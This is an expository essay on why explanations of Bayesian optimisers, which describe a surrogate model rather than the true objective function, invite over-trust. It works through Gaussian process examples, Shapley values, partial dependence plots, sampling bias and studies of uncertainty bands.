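# Over-trust in explanations of automated optimisers

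## What a surrogate model knows and what its explanation describes

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings of a system when each trial is slow or costly and nobody has a formula that links settings to results. Engineers use it for hyperparameter optimisation, which means choosing the settings of a machine-learning algorithm, such as its learning rate. Laboratories use it to choose reaction conditions or tune instruments. The unknown relation between settings and results is the *objective function*, and one real trial, such as training a network once, is an *evaluation*. Because evaluations are scarce, the method fits a fast statistical model, called the *surrogate model*, to the few results it has and uses that model to choose what to try next.

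People who work with an optimiser often want to know why it proposed a setting, or which settings matter. The software has access to the objective function only through evaluations, so its explanation usually describes the surrogate model, which is an estimate of that function. The estimate is fairly good near past evaluations and often poor elsewhere. A person who takes the explanation for a full and correct account of the problem therefore trusts it too much. Few experiments have measured this over-trust in people using an optimiser. Most of the relevant evidence comes from people using other kinds of AI, or from simulations without people, so it supports weaker conclusions about optimisers.

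### The search loop

A typical case comes from quantum computing, where Walton, García-Caspueñas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Calibrating Entangling Gates via Surrogate-Based Optimization*, tuned the controls of a gate that entangles two trapped ions. The controls drift, so operators must recalibrate them regularly, and a physical model good enough to do the job by calculation is expensive to build. The team used a general-purpose surrogate instead. On real hardware with four control parameters, the search needed 44 evaluations on average, give or take 11, with 100 repeated measurements in each. It ran, like most such searches, as a loop:

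1. The optimiser evaluates a handful of starting settings, often random ones.
2. It fits the surrogate to the results.
3. It computes a score for untried settings from the surrogate's predictions and their uncertainty. This score is the *acquisition function*.
4. It evaluates the setting with the best score.
5. It adds the new result to the data, refits the surrogate and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out.

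Versions of the loop differ in which setting they return. The loop in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues, 2024) returns the best setting it evaluated. The loop of Walton and colleagues returns the setting with the highest score predicted by the surrogate. This is sensible when measurements are noisy, because a lucky reading can make a mediocre setting look best. But it means the final answer is also a prediction, possibly for a setting that nobody has evaluated.

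Some newer designs in which a large language model runs the search also use a surrogate. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), a language-model agent delegates the statistical modelling and the acquisition function to a conventional Bayesian program.

### What a Gaussian process computes

The most common surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a mean and standard deviation for the result at every setting. It starts from a prior, which gives the expected result and variance before any evaluation. It also needs a kernel, a function that sets how similar the results at two settings are expected to be. The kernel's value usually falls as the settings get farther apart, so each evaluation mainly affects predictions for nearby settings.

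Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, a tutorial for scientists, derive the two formulas that follow from this. The predicted mean at a setting x is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the surprises so far, that is, of the differences between each result and the prior mean. The variance at x is the prior variance minus whatever the evaluations near x take away. In symbols:

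μ(x) = m + **k**ᵀ(**K** + s²**I**)⁻¹(**y** − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + s²**I**)⁻¹**k**

Here m is the prior mean and **y** is the list of results. **K** contains the kernel value for each pair of evaluated settings, and **k** contains the kernel values between x and each evaluated setting. The measurement noise has variance s², and **I** is the identity matrix.

The acquisition function then combines the two numbers. When the aim is a low result, a common choice is the confidence bound, μ(x) − λσ(x), and the optimiser evaluates the setting where the bound is lowest. A low predicted mean or a large standard deviation lowers the bound. Choosing a setting for its low predicted mean is *exploitation*, and choosing one because little is known about it is *exploration*. λ sets the balance between them. Walton and colleagues wanted a high score, so they added the standard deviation instead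 of subtracting it and chose the setting with the highest bound.

### An example with two evaluations

Suppose a Gaussian process over a single setting x has prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two values of x. Two noise-free evaluations gave 1 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1. Halfway between them, the kernel value to each evaluation is exp(−0.125), or about 0.88, so both are informative there, and the predicted mean is 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.17. At x = 4, the kernel values are only 0.0003 and 0.011, so the data have almost no weight, and the predicted mean is about 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.

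| x | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Confidence bound (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.74 | −0.69 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

An optimiser searching for a low result would choose x = 4 from these five, and the −1.00 comes entirely from the standard deviation.

On a plot, the predicted mean drops to almost 0 by x = 2 and then stays flat. It is flat because the prior mean is flat, and at that distance the model relies only on the prior. The 0 and the 1 at x = 4 are values somebody set before the search began. A reader could easily take the flat stretch to mean that the setting has no effect beyond 2, but no evaluation supports that.

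One way to tell a prior from a finding is to change the prior, keep the same two evaluations, and see which predictions change. Yu and colleagues give zero as the default mean when nothing is known in advance. *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (Perrone, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial tuning service that first normalises the results so that zero stands for their average. In the example the average is 0.75. Subtracting it before the fit and adding it back afterwards changes the prediction at x = 0.5 only a little, from 0.82 to 0.75, but changes the prediction at x = 4 from 0 to 0.74. The kernel also affects the predictions. With the original prior mean and a kernel of exp(−d²/8), which doubles the distance over which each evaluation has influence, the prediction at x = 4 becomes −0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.89.

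If the explanation includes the standard deviation, a reader can see that the prediction at x = 4 is uncertain. This warning is limited because the results **y** do not appear in the variance formula, as Goswami (2026) points out in *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. If the evaluation at x = 1 had returned 50 instead of 0.5, the standard deviation at x = 0.5 would still be 0.17, as long as the kernel stayed the same. A small standard deviation therefore means that there are evaluations nearby, and in Goswami's words it is "not a calibrated measure of accuracy". Uncertainty is *calibrated* when it matches the actual error, so that 95% intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time.

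The software also estimates the kernel's parameters from the same few results. The usual method picks the single set of parameters that makes the observed results most probable. Perrone and colleagues found this method more prone to overfitting early in a search, when observations are few, than a slower alternative that averages over many plausible kernels. Walton and colleagues used the usual method to fit their quantum surrogate. If the resulting kernel is wrong, the standard deviations computed from it are wrong too.

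Surrogates can be very accurate where evaluations are dense. On a standard two-dimensional test surface, Goswami shows that a Gaussian process captures only a crude outline from three points but closely matches the true surface from thirty, within the region the points cover. Goswami applies surrogates to chemistry, where the program builds one for a single search and then discards it, because it needs accuracy only along the path the search takes. An optimiser can therefore succeed with a surrogate that is wrong over most of its range. A good final setting is evidence about the area near that setting, but gives little support to an explanation of the rest of the range.

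### Four things an explanation may describe

Someone explaining the two-evaluation search could make any of these statements:

- *About the objective function:* at x = 4 the result is about 0.
- *About the surrogate:* the model predicts about 0 at x = 4, with a standard deviation of 1.
- *About one proposal:* the optimiser chose x = 4 because the standard deviation there is large.
- *About the history of the search:* the optimiser has evaluated x = 0 and x = 1, and nothing beyond.

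An explanation's statements about the optimiser and about the objective function sound alike, and a hurried reader may not notice which kind they are reading. Only the statements about the objective function are guesses, and checking one requires evaluating the function. Anyone with the program and its log can confirm the rest.

*Building Trust in Black-box Optimization* (Nezami and Anahideh, 2024) proposes separate measures of each input's importance to the objective function, to the surrogate, to exploration and to exploitation. It also proposes measures of how widely the search has ranged and how fast it has improved. In a simulated rover-steering task with 60 inputs, inputs 32 and 19 contributed strongly to exploration, but the first three and last three inputs had more effect on the result. A user who saw only the exploration chart and assumed it showed which inputs most affect the result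 would tune the wrong ones.

Rodemann and colleagues explain single proposals by dividing the acquisition score among the inputs. Singh, Brownlee and Cairns (2022), in *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic*, study the history of a search. They fit one surrogate to the first generation of a genetic algorithm's candidate solutions and another to all generations, then compare what the two learned about the problem. Their stated aim is to build the user's trust in the final solution. Rule-based explanations list promising ranges for each setting, and partial dependence plots show the average prediction as one setting varies. Both normally describe the surrogate.

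In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) see a basic difference between explaining Bayesian optimisation and the rest of explainable AI. An ordinary explanation concerns a known model, such as a credit-scoring network whose parameters are all on file, and the user wants to understand the model's decision. An explanation of Bayesian optimisation describes a surrogate model of an unknown function, but the user usually wants to understand the function itself.

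The word "surrogate" has two meanings, which can obscure what an explanation describes. In much of explainable AI, it means a simplified copy of a complicated model, made so that people can read it. In engineering, it means a fast stand-in for a computationally demanding simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* and note that the stand-in adds its own uncertainty and assumptions. An explanation of an optimiser can involve both, in which case the user is reading a simplified copy of a stand-in.

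### Perfect fidelity, false conclusion

*Fidelity* is how well an explanation matches the model it describes. The explanation "between x = 3 and x = 5 the setting makes no difference" fits the example's surrogate almost exactly, since the predicted mean changes by only about 0.01 over that range. Suppose the objective function has a deep valley at x = 4, with a result of −3, but still passes through both evaluated points. The surrogate and the explanation would not change, so fidelity would still be nearly perfect, but the explanation would badly mislead anyone looking for a low result.

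More elaborate explanations inherit the problem. Many of them use the *Shapley value*, a rule from the theory of cooperative games for dividing a total among the players who produced it. The players join one at a time. Each player's share is the amount by which the total changes when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. For an optimiser the players are the inputs, and the total may be a predicted result, a gain in accuracy or an acquisition score. With p inputs, and v(S) for the total that a subset S achieves, the share of input j is

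φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − 1 − |S|)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out j. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before j.

Suppose a network reaches 70% accuracy at its default settings. A new learning rate alone brings it to 80%, a new batch size alone to 72%, and both together to 90%. Changing the learning rate adds 10 points if done first and 18 if done second, so its share is the average, 14. Changing the batch size adds 2 points if done first and 10 if done second, so its share is 6. The shares sum to the full gain of 20 points.

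*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains hyperparameters this way, switching them from default to tuned values in every combination. Two hyperparameters require four training runs, but ten require 1,024, so a surrogate may replace the real evaluations. Suppose the 90% was a surrogate's prediction and nobody had trained the network with both changes. If real training gives 75%, the true shares are 6.5 points for the learning rate and −1.5 for the batch size. The Shapley calculation on the surrogate's prediction was done correctly, but it credited the batch size with a gain when the same calculation on the real runs gives it a loss.

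A better surrogate would fix that error, but even an accurate model may not show how the phenomenon works. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even when a model predicts well and its explanation is faithful, nobody may conclude that the phenomenon works the way the explanation describes, because the model can match outcomes through a different mechanism. Checking predictions tests the outcomes and checking fidelity tests the description of the model, but neither tests the mechanism behind the phenomenon. They do accept a reliable model as evidence about outcomes, and explanations as a source of hypotheses if theory or experiment supports them. This concession is less useful for an optimiser, because a surrogate fitted to ten evaluations often does not predict well.

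Trained readers take the step that Oh and Jin warn against. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP, a method for computing Shapley values, or LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. About 42.5% of the studies treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data behind it. The paper then tested such explanations in simulations where the true relationships were known. The explanations were reasonable on average, but some gave the wrong direction or relative strength for an effect even when the model predicted accurately, especially when inputs were correlated. The reviewed studies used ordinary predictive models, not optimisers, but an optimiser's surrogate is fitted to far less data, so its explanations probably deserve no more trust.

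Optimisers now come with explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) describes a system that shows experts the explanations from both methods alongside the model's predictions and uncertainty. The paper presents using both methods as a way for experts to identify the truly influential inputs with greater confidence. But if both methods explain the same model, agreement between them is evidence only about that model. The paper also suggests that experts consider discarding a candidate when its explanation conflicts with what they know of the field. This suggestion is sounder because it brings in information from outside the model.

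### Over-trust, overreliance and reading a surrogate as an oracle

*Over-trust* is more confidence in a system or an explanation than its accuracy warrants. *Overreliance* is following a system's output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as overreliance when people delegate a task they should have done themselves.

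Researchers usually measure reliance, because they can count it, and infer trust from it. The inference is imprecise because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. An engineer might run every setting an optimiser proposes while doubting most of them, because thinking up alternatives takes longer.

Cases of over-trust are even harder to count with optimisers. In an ordinary advice experiment, the AI recommends an answer that is either right or wrong, but a proposal to evaluate x = 4 is neither. If the result is bad, the search has lost one evaluation and the surrogate has gained a data point where it had none, so a person who accepts a poor proposal has not obviously trusted too much. But someone who concludes from the flat line that x has no effect beyond 2, and restricts the search to values below 2, has ruled out the evaluations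 that could have corrected the mistake.

That person is treating the surrogate as an oracle, a source of true answers about the objective function. Specialists normally use "oracle" to mean the real evaluation. Goswami uses it for a computationally demanding electronic-structure calculation, and Walton and colleagues write of a "physical oracle". Yu and colleagues use it for the real world or a high-fidelity simulation, but they also allow it to be a model trained on existing data when experiments are too expensive. They list "model-based insights" from the surrogate, such as how temperature influences yield, among the outputs of a finished search. A newcomer who looks for such insights without checking where the evaluations lie could make the same mistake as the person in the example.

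A person reads the surrogate as an oracle when they assert something about the objective function at settings nobody has evaluated, based only on the surrogate or its explanation, and with the confidence that a real result would justify. Using the surrogate to choose the next evaluation, which is its purpose, does not count, and neither does repeating a prediction together with its uncertainty. The assertion may be true and still show over-trust. If the objective function happens to be flat beyond 2, the reader of the flat line was right by luck, and an experimenter who only counted wrong answers would miss the over-trust. To detect it, the experimenter needs an objective function whose true shape is known, and has to ask people what they believe about untested settings and how sure they are, as well as observe what they do.

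## Hyperparameter plots that can point the wrong way

A common way to explain a tuning run is to plot how a network's error changes with one hyperparameter, such as layer width. The curve normally comes from the surrogate model, and it can rise where the true effect falls. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, compared such curves with objective functions whose true shape they could compute. The experiments had no human readers, so they show how wrong a plot can be but not how many people would believe it.

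### An average over predictions

Suppose a data scientist wants to know how layer width, w, affects a network's error, f. The error also depends on the other hyperparameters, z, such as the learning rate and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). A single curve for width therefore has to average over z. The *partial dependence* of f on w is the mean error at width w when all combinations of the other settings are equally likely:

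PD(w) = average of f(w, z) over all z

Computing this exactly would take far too many training runs, so the software makes two approximations. It replaces f with the surrogate's predicted mean, μ, and it replaces the average over all combinations with an average over n random ones, z₁ to zₙ. The result is a Monte Carlo estimate, which means an average over random samples:

PD(w) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ μ(w, zᵢ)

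A *partial dependence plot* shows this estimate at a series of widths. Moosbauer and colleagues used 20 grid points and 1,000 random combinations, so each plot used 20,000 predictions from a surrogate fitted to at most 250 evaluations. A larger n makes the average smoother but adds no information about f.

For one fixed combination zᵢ, the predictions along w form an individual conditional expectation curve. The plot is the average of n such curves, some of which may pass through regions where the optimiser has evaluated very few configurations.

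### How sampling bias gets into the average

An efficient optimiser runs most of its evaluations in promising regions. This uneven spread is called *sampling bias*, and it helps the search because training more bad networks would waste evaluations. The plot, however, weights every combination of the other settings equally, so a prediction from a region with one evaluation, or none, counts as much as a prediction from a region with fifty.

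A small example shows how this can reverse a curve. Suppose layers are either narrow or wide and dropout is either low or high. The optimiser makes ten evaluations. Six use wide layers and low dropout and give an error of 10%, three use narrow layers and low dropout and give 20%, and one uses wide layers and high dropout and gives 30%. It never tries narrow layers with high dropout. Suppose that combination is so far from all the evaluations that the surrogate predicts its prior mean there, which the program has set to the average error so far, 15%.

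| | Narrow layers | Wide layers |
|---|---|---|
| True error, low dropout | 20 | 10 |
| True error, high dropout | 40 | 30 |
| **True partial dependence** | **30** | **20** |
| Surrogate, low dropout | 20 | 10 |
| Surrogate, high dropout | 15 | 30 |
| **Plotted partial dependence** | **17.5** | **20** |

Wide layers reduce the error by 10 points at either level of dropout, but the plot shows them increasing it by 2.5. Three of the surrogate's four predictions are exactly right. The fourth is for a region the optimiser avoided, where the surrogate predicts the average error from the search. That prediction is far too low because a successful search consists mostly of good results.

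Moosbauer and colleagues suggest that data scientists compare the surrogate's explanation with their own expectations. Agreement may increase their confidence that the system works, and disagreement may lead them to a bug in the code or a new theoretical insight. In the example, there is no bug to find and nothing new to learn about networks. Agreement would also be weak evidence that the system works, because a default value can match an expectation by chance.

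### A band around the curve

The surrogate gives a standard deviation with each prediction, so a plot can show its own uncertainty. For a Gaussian process, the n predictions behind one point of the curve follow a joint normal distribution. Write Cᵢⱼ for the covariance between the predictions at (w, zᵢ) and (w, zⱼ), which is positive when the two are likely to be too high or too low together. Cᵢᵢ is then the variance of a single prediction. The variance of the average is

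V(w) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ

and the 95% confidence band runs 1.96 standard deviations, √V(w), above and below the curve. In their experiments, Moosbauer and colleagues used a simpler formula that leaves out the covariances between different predictions and averages the pointwise variances:

V*(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ

The simpler variance is never smaller than the exact one. The difference between two predictions has variance Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ, and no variance is negative, so Cᵢⱼ is at most (Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ)/2. Replacing every Cᵢⱼ in the exact formula with this upper limit gives the simpler formula, (1/n) Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ. The two are equal only when all the predictions would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel in the average, and the exact formula accounts for this. With 1,000 independent predictions of equal variance, the exact band would be about 32 times narrower.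 Real predictions from neighbouring settings are correlated, so the gap is usually smaller.

Suppose the surrogate's standard deviation in the example is 1 point for the three combinations with evaluations and 12 points for the one without. At narrow layers the simpler variance is (1² + 12²)/2 = 72.5, which gives a band from about 1 to 34 that contains the true value, 30. If the two predictions are uncorrelated, the exact variance is half as large, and the band runs from about 6 to 29, which just excludes the true value. Either band is wide enough to show that the small rise in the curve means little.

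Some plotting software draws a different band, based on the spread of the individual curves. That band shows how much the predictions vary with the other hyperparameters, and it can be narrow even when the model has almost no information. Moosbauer and colleagues describe a surrogate that predicts the same value everywhere with a variance of 100. All its curves coincide, so their spread is zero.

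### Splitting the space by uncertainty

A wide band tells the reader to distrust the plot but offers nothing in its place. In the example, the surrogate has accurate information about low dropout, and the average hides it. Moosbauer and colleagues therefore divide the space into regions and draw a plot for each. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each random combination zᵢ, compute the surrogate's variance at every grid point of w. This gives one uncertainty curve per combination.
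2. Consider every way of dividing the combinations in two by a threshold on one hyperparameter other than w, such as dropout above or below 0.4.
3. For each division, add up the squared distances between the uncertainty curves and the average curve of their group. Keep the division with the smallest total.
4. Repeat within each group until a stopping rule applies, such as a maximum number of splits.

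In the example, the algorithm would split on dropout. The low-dropout plot correctly falls from 20 to 10, with a narrow band. The high-dropout plot rises from 15 to 30, with a band of about 24 points either side at the narrow end. The original plot is the average of these two.

The algorithm never splits on width, so each regional plot still covers the full range of widths, and its band can widen at widths the search neglected. The regional plot for low dropout shows the effect of width only at low dropout, and someone who applies it to high dropout is again making a claim about settings the optimiser barely tried.

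### What the experiments found

The first experiment used the Styblinski–Tang function, a standard test function that applies the same formula to each input and adds the results. Moosbauer and colleagues optimised it in 3, 5 and 8 dimensions with budgets of 80, 150 and 250 evaluations. They varied the sampling bias by changing the acquisition function's weight on uncertainty, and ran every version 30 times.

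They scored each plot by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the true curve is under the band. Apart from a constant, the score at one grid point is ln s + e²/(2s²), where s is the standard deviation that sets the band's width and e is the distance between the plotted and true curves. A lower score is better. A needlessly wide band raises the first term, and a band too narrow for the error raises the second.

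Searches with less sampling bias gave narrower bands and better scores, as expected. The table compares the plot for the region around the best setting, after three splits, with the plot for the whole space.

| Dimensions | Sampling bias | Band narrower by | Score better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | low | 14% | 11% |
| 3 | medium | 37% | 8% |
| 3 | high | 35% | −2% |
| 5 | low | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | medium | 37% | 8% |
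| 5 | high | 33% | −2% |
| 8 | low | 10% | 2% |
| 8 | medium | 23% | 3% |
| 8 | high | 20% | 4% |

The bands always narrowed, and in most rows they narrowed by much more than the scores improved. In two of the three high-bias rows, the band shrank by about a third while the score became slightly worse.

The second experiment tuned seven hyperparameters of a neural network on 35 classification datasets, with 200 evaluations per search and 30 repetitions. Training networks at every grid point to find the true effect would have taken too much computation, so the team used a public collection of results for 2,000 random configurations per dataset. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to these results and used it as the objective function. The "true" curves are therefore a model's predictions too, but that model was fitted to ten times as many results as the optimiser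 used, spread evenly over the space.

After six splits, the average band in the region around the best configuration had narrowed by 31% (number of layers) to 52% (momentum). At the best configuration, it had narrowed by 51% to 62%. The scores improved by 12% to 25%. Some of these gains could have come from looking near the best configuration, where evaluations are dense. To check, the team drew plots for a plain neighbourhood of the same size around it. Those bands narrowed by only 8% to 23%, and the scores hardly changed, so the choice of region accounts for much of the benefit.

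The clearest failure of an ordinary plot came from the "shuttle" dataset. In one run, the plot for the whole space showed the network's error increasing with the maximum number of units per layer, when it actually decreased. A user who trusted the plot would have chosen smaller layers, or removed large ones from the next search, and made the network worse. The band was wide enough to show that the curve was unreliable, but the usual plot shows only the mean and would have left the band out. After six splits, the regional band was 62% narrower and the score 49% better. Moosbauer and colleagues picked this run as an illustration and do not say how often a plot slopes the wrong way.

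### Narrower bands with a worse fit

Splitting made the plots more misleading on some datasets, which can't be seen from the averages. On the dataset "helena", the bands narrowed by 43% on average while the scores worsened by 20%, with worse scores for all seven hyperparameters. On "connect-4", the bands narrowed by 47%, but the score for one hyperparameter was 84% worse. In at least 16 of the 35 datasets, one or more hyperparameters had a regional plot that scored worse on average than the plot for the whole space.

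Suppose the plotted curve is 1 point from the truth and the standard deviation is also 1. Halving the standard deviation without moving the curve lowers the first term of the score formula by 0.69 but raises the second from 0.5 to 2, so the score gets worse by 0.81. If the curve were only 0.2 points from the truth, the same narrowing would improve the score by 0.63. Narrowing helps only if the curve is already close enough to the truth, and a user tuning a real network has no true curve to compare it with.

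This makes it hard to decide when to stop splitting. In one run, two splits narrowed the band by 5% and improved the score by 5%, but after six splits the band was no narrower than at the start and the score was 28% worse. Moosbauer and colleagues explain that estimates become less accurate when few samples remain in a region. They suggest that users check the plots after each split and stop when satisfied, or set a threshold for how much the band should narrow. Both rules depend on the curve and the band, which are what the user can see. Someone who keeps splitting until the plot looks convincing could therefore end up trusting it more after it has become worse.

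### Whether the band deserves trust

The surrogate's standard deviations determine the band, so any error in the kernel also affects the band. To test how a wrong kernel changes the plot, Moosbauer and colleagues built an objective function from a Gaussian process with a known kernel. They then fitted one surrogate with that kernel and another with a kernel meant for smoother functions, using 30 random evaluations for each, and repeated the test 50 times.

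In three dimensions, the wrong kernel worsened the average score of one variance formula from 3.61 to 5.10 and nearly tripled its standard deviation between runs. The other formula's score changed little, from 4.47 to 4.62. The paper is inconsistent about which formula is which. Its conclusion describes the exact formula as the sensitive one, but its table lists the unstable figures under the simpler formula. The conclusion is more plausible, because the exact formula relies on covariances that a wrong kernel distorts, and its narrower band leaves less room for error. In five and eight dimensions, the wrong kernel made much less difference.

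One remedy is to average over many plausible kernels instead of choosing one. *ORTHOBO* (2026) cites work that made searches more robust by combining several kernels or types of surrogate. A band from such an average also includes some of the uncertainty about which kernel is right, but only among the kernels that were averaged.

A Gaussian process surrogate returns to its prior uncertainty far from the data, but ordinary neural networks may not. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) write in *TrustMix* that a common type of network continues its last linear trend outward, and that its stated uncertainty may not grow at all. If such a network were the surrogate, the band could be narrow in exactly the regions the search had barely covered, and the splitting algorithm might group them with the well-explored ones. Their remedy blends the network's prediction with a fallback distribution chosen by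 the user, and gives the fallback more weight as a setting gets farther from the data. They stress that the fallback is an assumption, because the data alone cannot determine how a function behaves far away from them.

A user could also check the band against results. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* why this rarely works with the few evaluations a search provides. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the expected share of results below its predicted p-quantile is p, but with N independent test results the observed share has variance p(1 − p)/N. For the predicted median, where the expected share is half, ten results give a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model could easily have seven of ten results on one side of the median and look miscalibrated, while a poorly calibrated one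 could pass. Making the check ten times more precise requires a hundred times as many results.

An optimiser's evaluations are also not independent. They cluster in good regions, which Foldager and colleagues expect to make the check even less reliable. Because of this clustering, testing the surrogate on held-out evaluations mostly tests it where it has the most data, whereas the doubtful part of a partial dependence plot comes from regions with no evaluations to hold out.

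Foldager and colleagues measured the problem on artificial functions, where they could generate 1,000 evenly spread test points. They trained four kinds of surrogate on 100 points each, in 1,000 experiments per kind. With randomly placed training points, the Gaussian process had a mean squared calibration error of 0.003, a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between stated and observed shares. When the optimiser chose 90 of the 100 points, the error was 0.017, or about 13 percentage points. All four kinds were somewhat overconfident, meaning that enlarging their standard deviations improved their calibration.

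*Recalibration* is meant to correct such errors by learning from past results how stated probabilities relate to observed frequencies. It reduced the calibration error on the artificial functions, but raised the Gaussian process's error from 0.019 to 0.041 when the team tuned a small network to recognise handwritten digits. With so few results, the correction can fit chance variation and make the model's calibration worse.

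Only severe miscalibration did much harm to the search. At the same level of calibration error, overconfident surrogates tended to find better settings than underconfident ones. A successful search is therefore little evidence that the uncertainty bands on its plots are right. Foldager and colleagues note that recalibration may matter more to people who also want to learn about the underlying function, as people who read the plots do.

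### Spending evaluations on the explanation

Splitting and recalibration both use the evaluations that the search already made. Another approach is to choose some evaluations to make the plot more accurate. Moosbauer, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution*, partly because regional plots still don't show the whole space accurately. They also note that popular tuning packages, including Optuna and scikit-optimize, offered plots or importance scores without addressing sampling bias.

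Their method builds on Bayesian Algorithm Execution, a technique for estimating any quantity that an algorithm could compute from the objective function. Here the algorithm is the plot calculation, and it would need the true error at every grid point and random combination. For each candidate setting x, the method estimates how much an evaluation there would reveal about those values:

gain(x) = H[f(x) | data] − E( H[f(x) | data, plot values] )

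H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is an average. The first term is the present uncertainty about the result at x. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the values in the plot calculation were known. To estimate the second term, the program draws 20 plausible objective functions from the surrogate, runs the plot calculation on each, and averages over them. The larger the gain, the more the result at x is expected to reduce uncertainty about the plot, so the program evaluates the setting with the largest gain.

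An optimiser that chose every point to improve the plots would draw good plots but find poor settings. BOBAX therefore alternates between improving the plots and using an ordinary acquisition function to search for good settings. In tests on five artificial functions, with 20 repetitions, plots from an ordinary search had 67% more error than plots from random search by the end of the budget, while those from BOBAX had 3% more. Halfway through, BOBAX's plots had 16% less error than random search's. On one of the functions, the ordinary search also produced plots that ranked the values of a setting in the wrong order, which could mislead someone using the plot to choose a value.

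The search performed somewhat worse as a result. At the end of the budget, its *regret*, the gap between the best result found and the true optimum, was about four times that of the ordinary search. The paper describes this as little or no compromise, which is reasonable if the ordinary search came extremely close to the optimum. Random search did far worse, with a regret over 900 times as large. A user who needs the best possible performance might still object.

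In a more realistic test, the team tuned neural networks on 15 datasets with an adaptive version. It uses evaluations to improve the plots until their bands narrow to a width the user has chosen, here 1.5 percentage points of accuracy either side. It then uses the rest of the budget for the search. It reached the chosen width in about half as many iterations as the ordinary search.

| Method | Relative plot error | Final network error |
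|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.57 | 19.38% |
| Adaptive BOBAX | 0.52 | 19.94% |
| Plot evaluations only | 0.51 | 23.97% |
| Random search | 0.49 | 22.56% |

The adaptive version reduced the plot error by about 9% and raised the network's error by about half a percentage point. The bands reached the target much sooner, but the final plots were only slightly more accurate, so a narrow band was again a poor guide to the curve's accuracy.

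The kernel matters here too, because it affects the surrogate's uncertainty, which determines both where to evaluate and when the plot is good enough. Moosbauer and colleagues call a suitable choice of the kernel's parameters crucial. For their tests, they fixed these parameters in advance, using 200 random points per function. That was more than the entire budget of any search on the artificial functions, and ordinary users could not run that many extra evaluations.

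A simpler option is to replace every second proposal with a random setting. The team ranked 17 methods on plot accuracy and search performance together, where a lower rank is better. BOBAX had an average rank of 4.88, the search with random settings 5.49, and the ordinary search 6.28. Adding random settings therefore achieved more than half of BOBAX's improvement over the ordinary search, without relying on the surrogate's uncertainty estimates to choose those settings.

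### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Specialists already know that an optimiser's uneven sampling can bias naive plots. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026), which measures the importance of hyperparameters when some exist only for certain values of others, repeats this warning. Newer methods differ in whether they show the reader the surrogate's uncertainty.

*The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) reports the uncertainty in its estimates of each hyperparameter's average effect. The study calculates each effect from a surrogate model, repeats the calculation for many plausible sets of the surrogate's parameters, and includes the variation among the results in the stated uncertainty. It also used settings spread systematically over the space, which avoided an optimiser's sampling bias. Systematic sampling suits research into how hyperparameters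 behave, but a user who mainly wants a good network would have to run many evaluations in poor regions.

HyperSHAP, the Shapley-value method of Wever and colleagues, provides a bound on the error but no uncertainty band. If the surrogate's predictions are off by at most ε, the Shapley values are off by at most 2ε, because each value averages differences between two predictions and each prediction can be off by ε. Suppose the method attributes 6 points of accuracy to a new batch size. If the surrogate can be wrong by 5 points, the true share could be anywhere from −4 to 16, so the change might have lowered accuracy. The bound is also hard to use, because ε is the surrogate's largest error across all the configurations used in the calculation, and nobody can determine that from a few evaluations.

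An early explanation can change a lot as a search continues. Wever and colleagues explained the surrogate of a search with 6,000 evaluations after 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% of the budget. After 1%, or 60 evaluations, which is more than many real searches run, the explanation contained many large interactions among several hyperparameters. Most of these shrank as results accumulated. One important hyperparameter stood out from the start, but a second did not emerge until the 25% mark, after 1,500 evaluations. Wever and colleagues interpret the early interactions as a sign of the surrogate's uncertainty, but a reader who saw only the first chart, with no uncertainty band, could easily mistake them for properties of the network.

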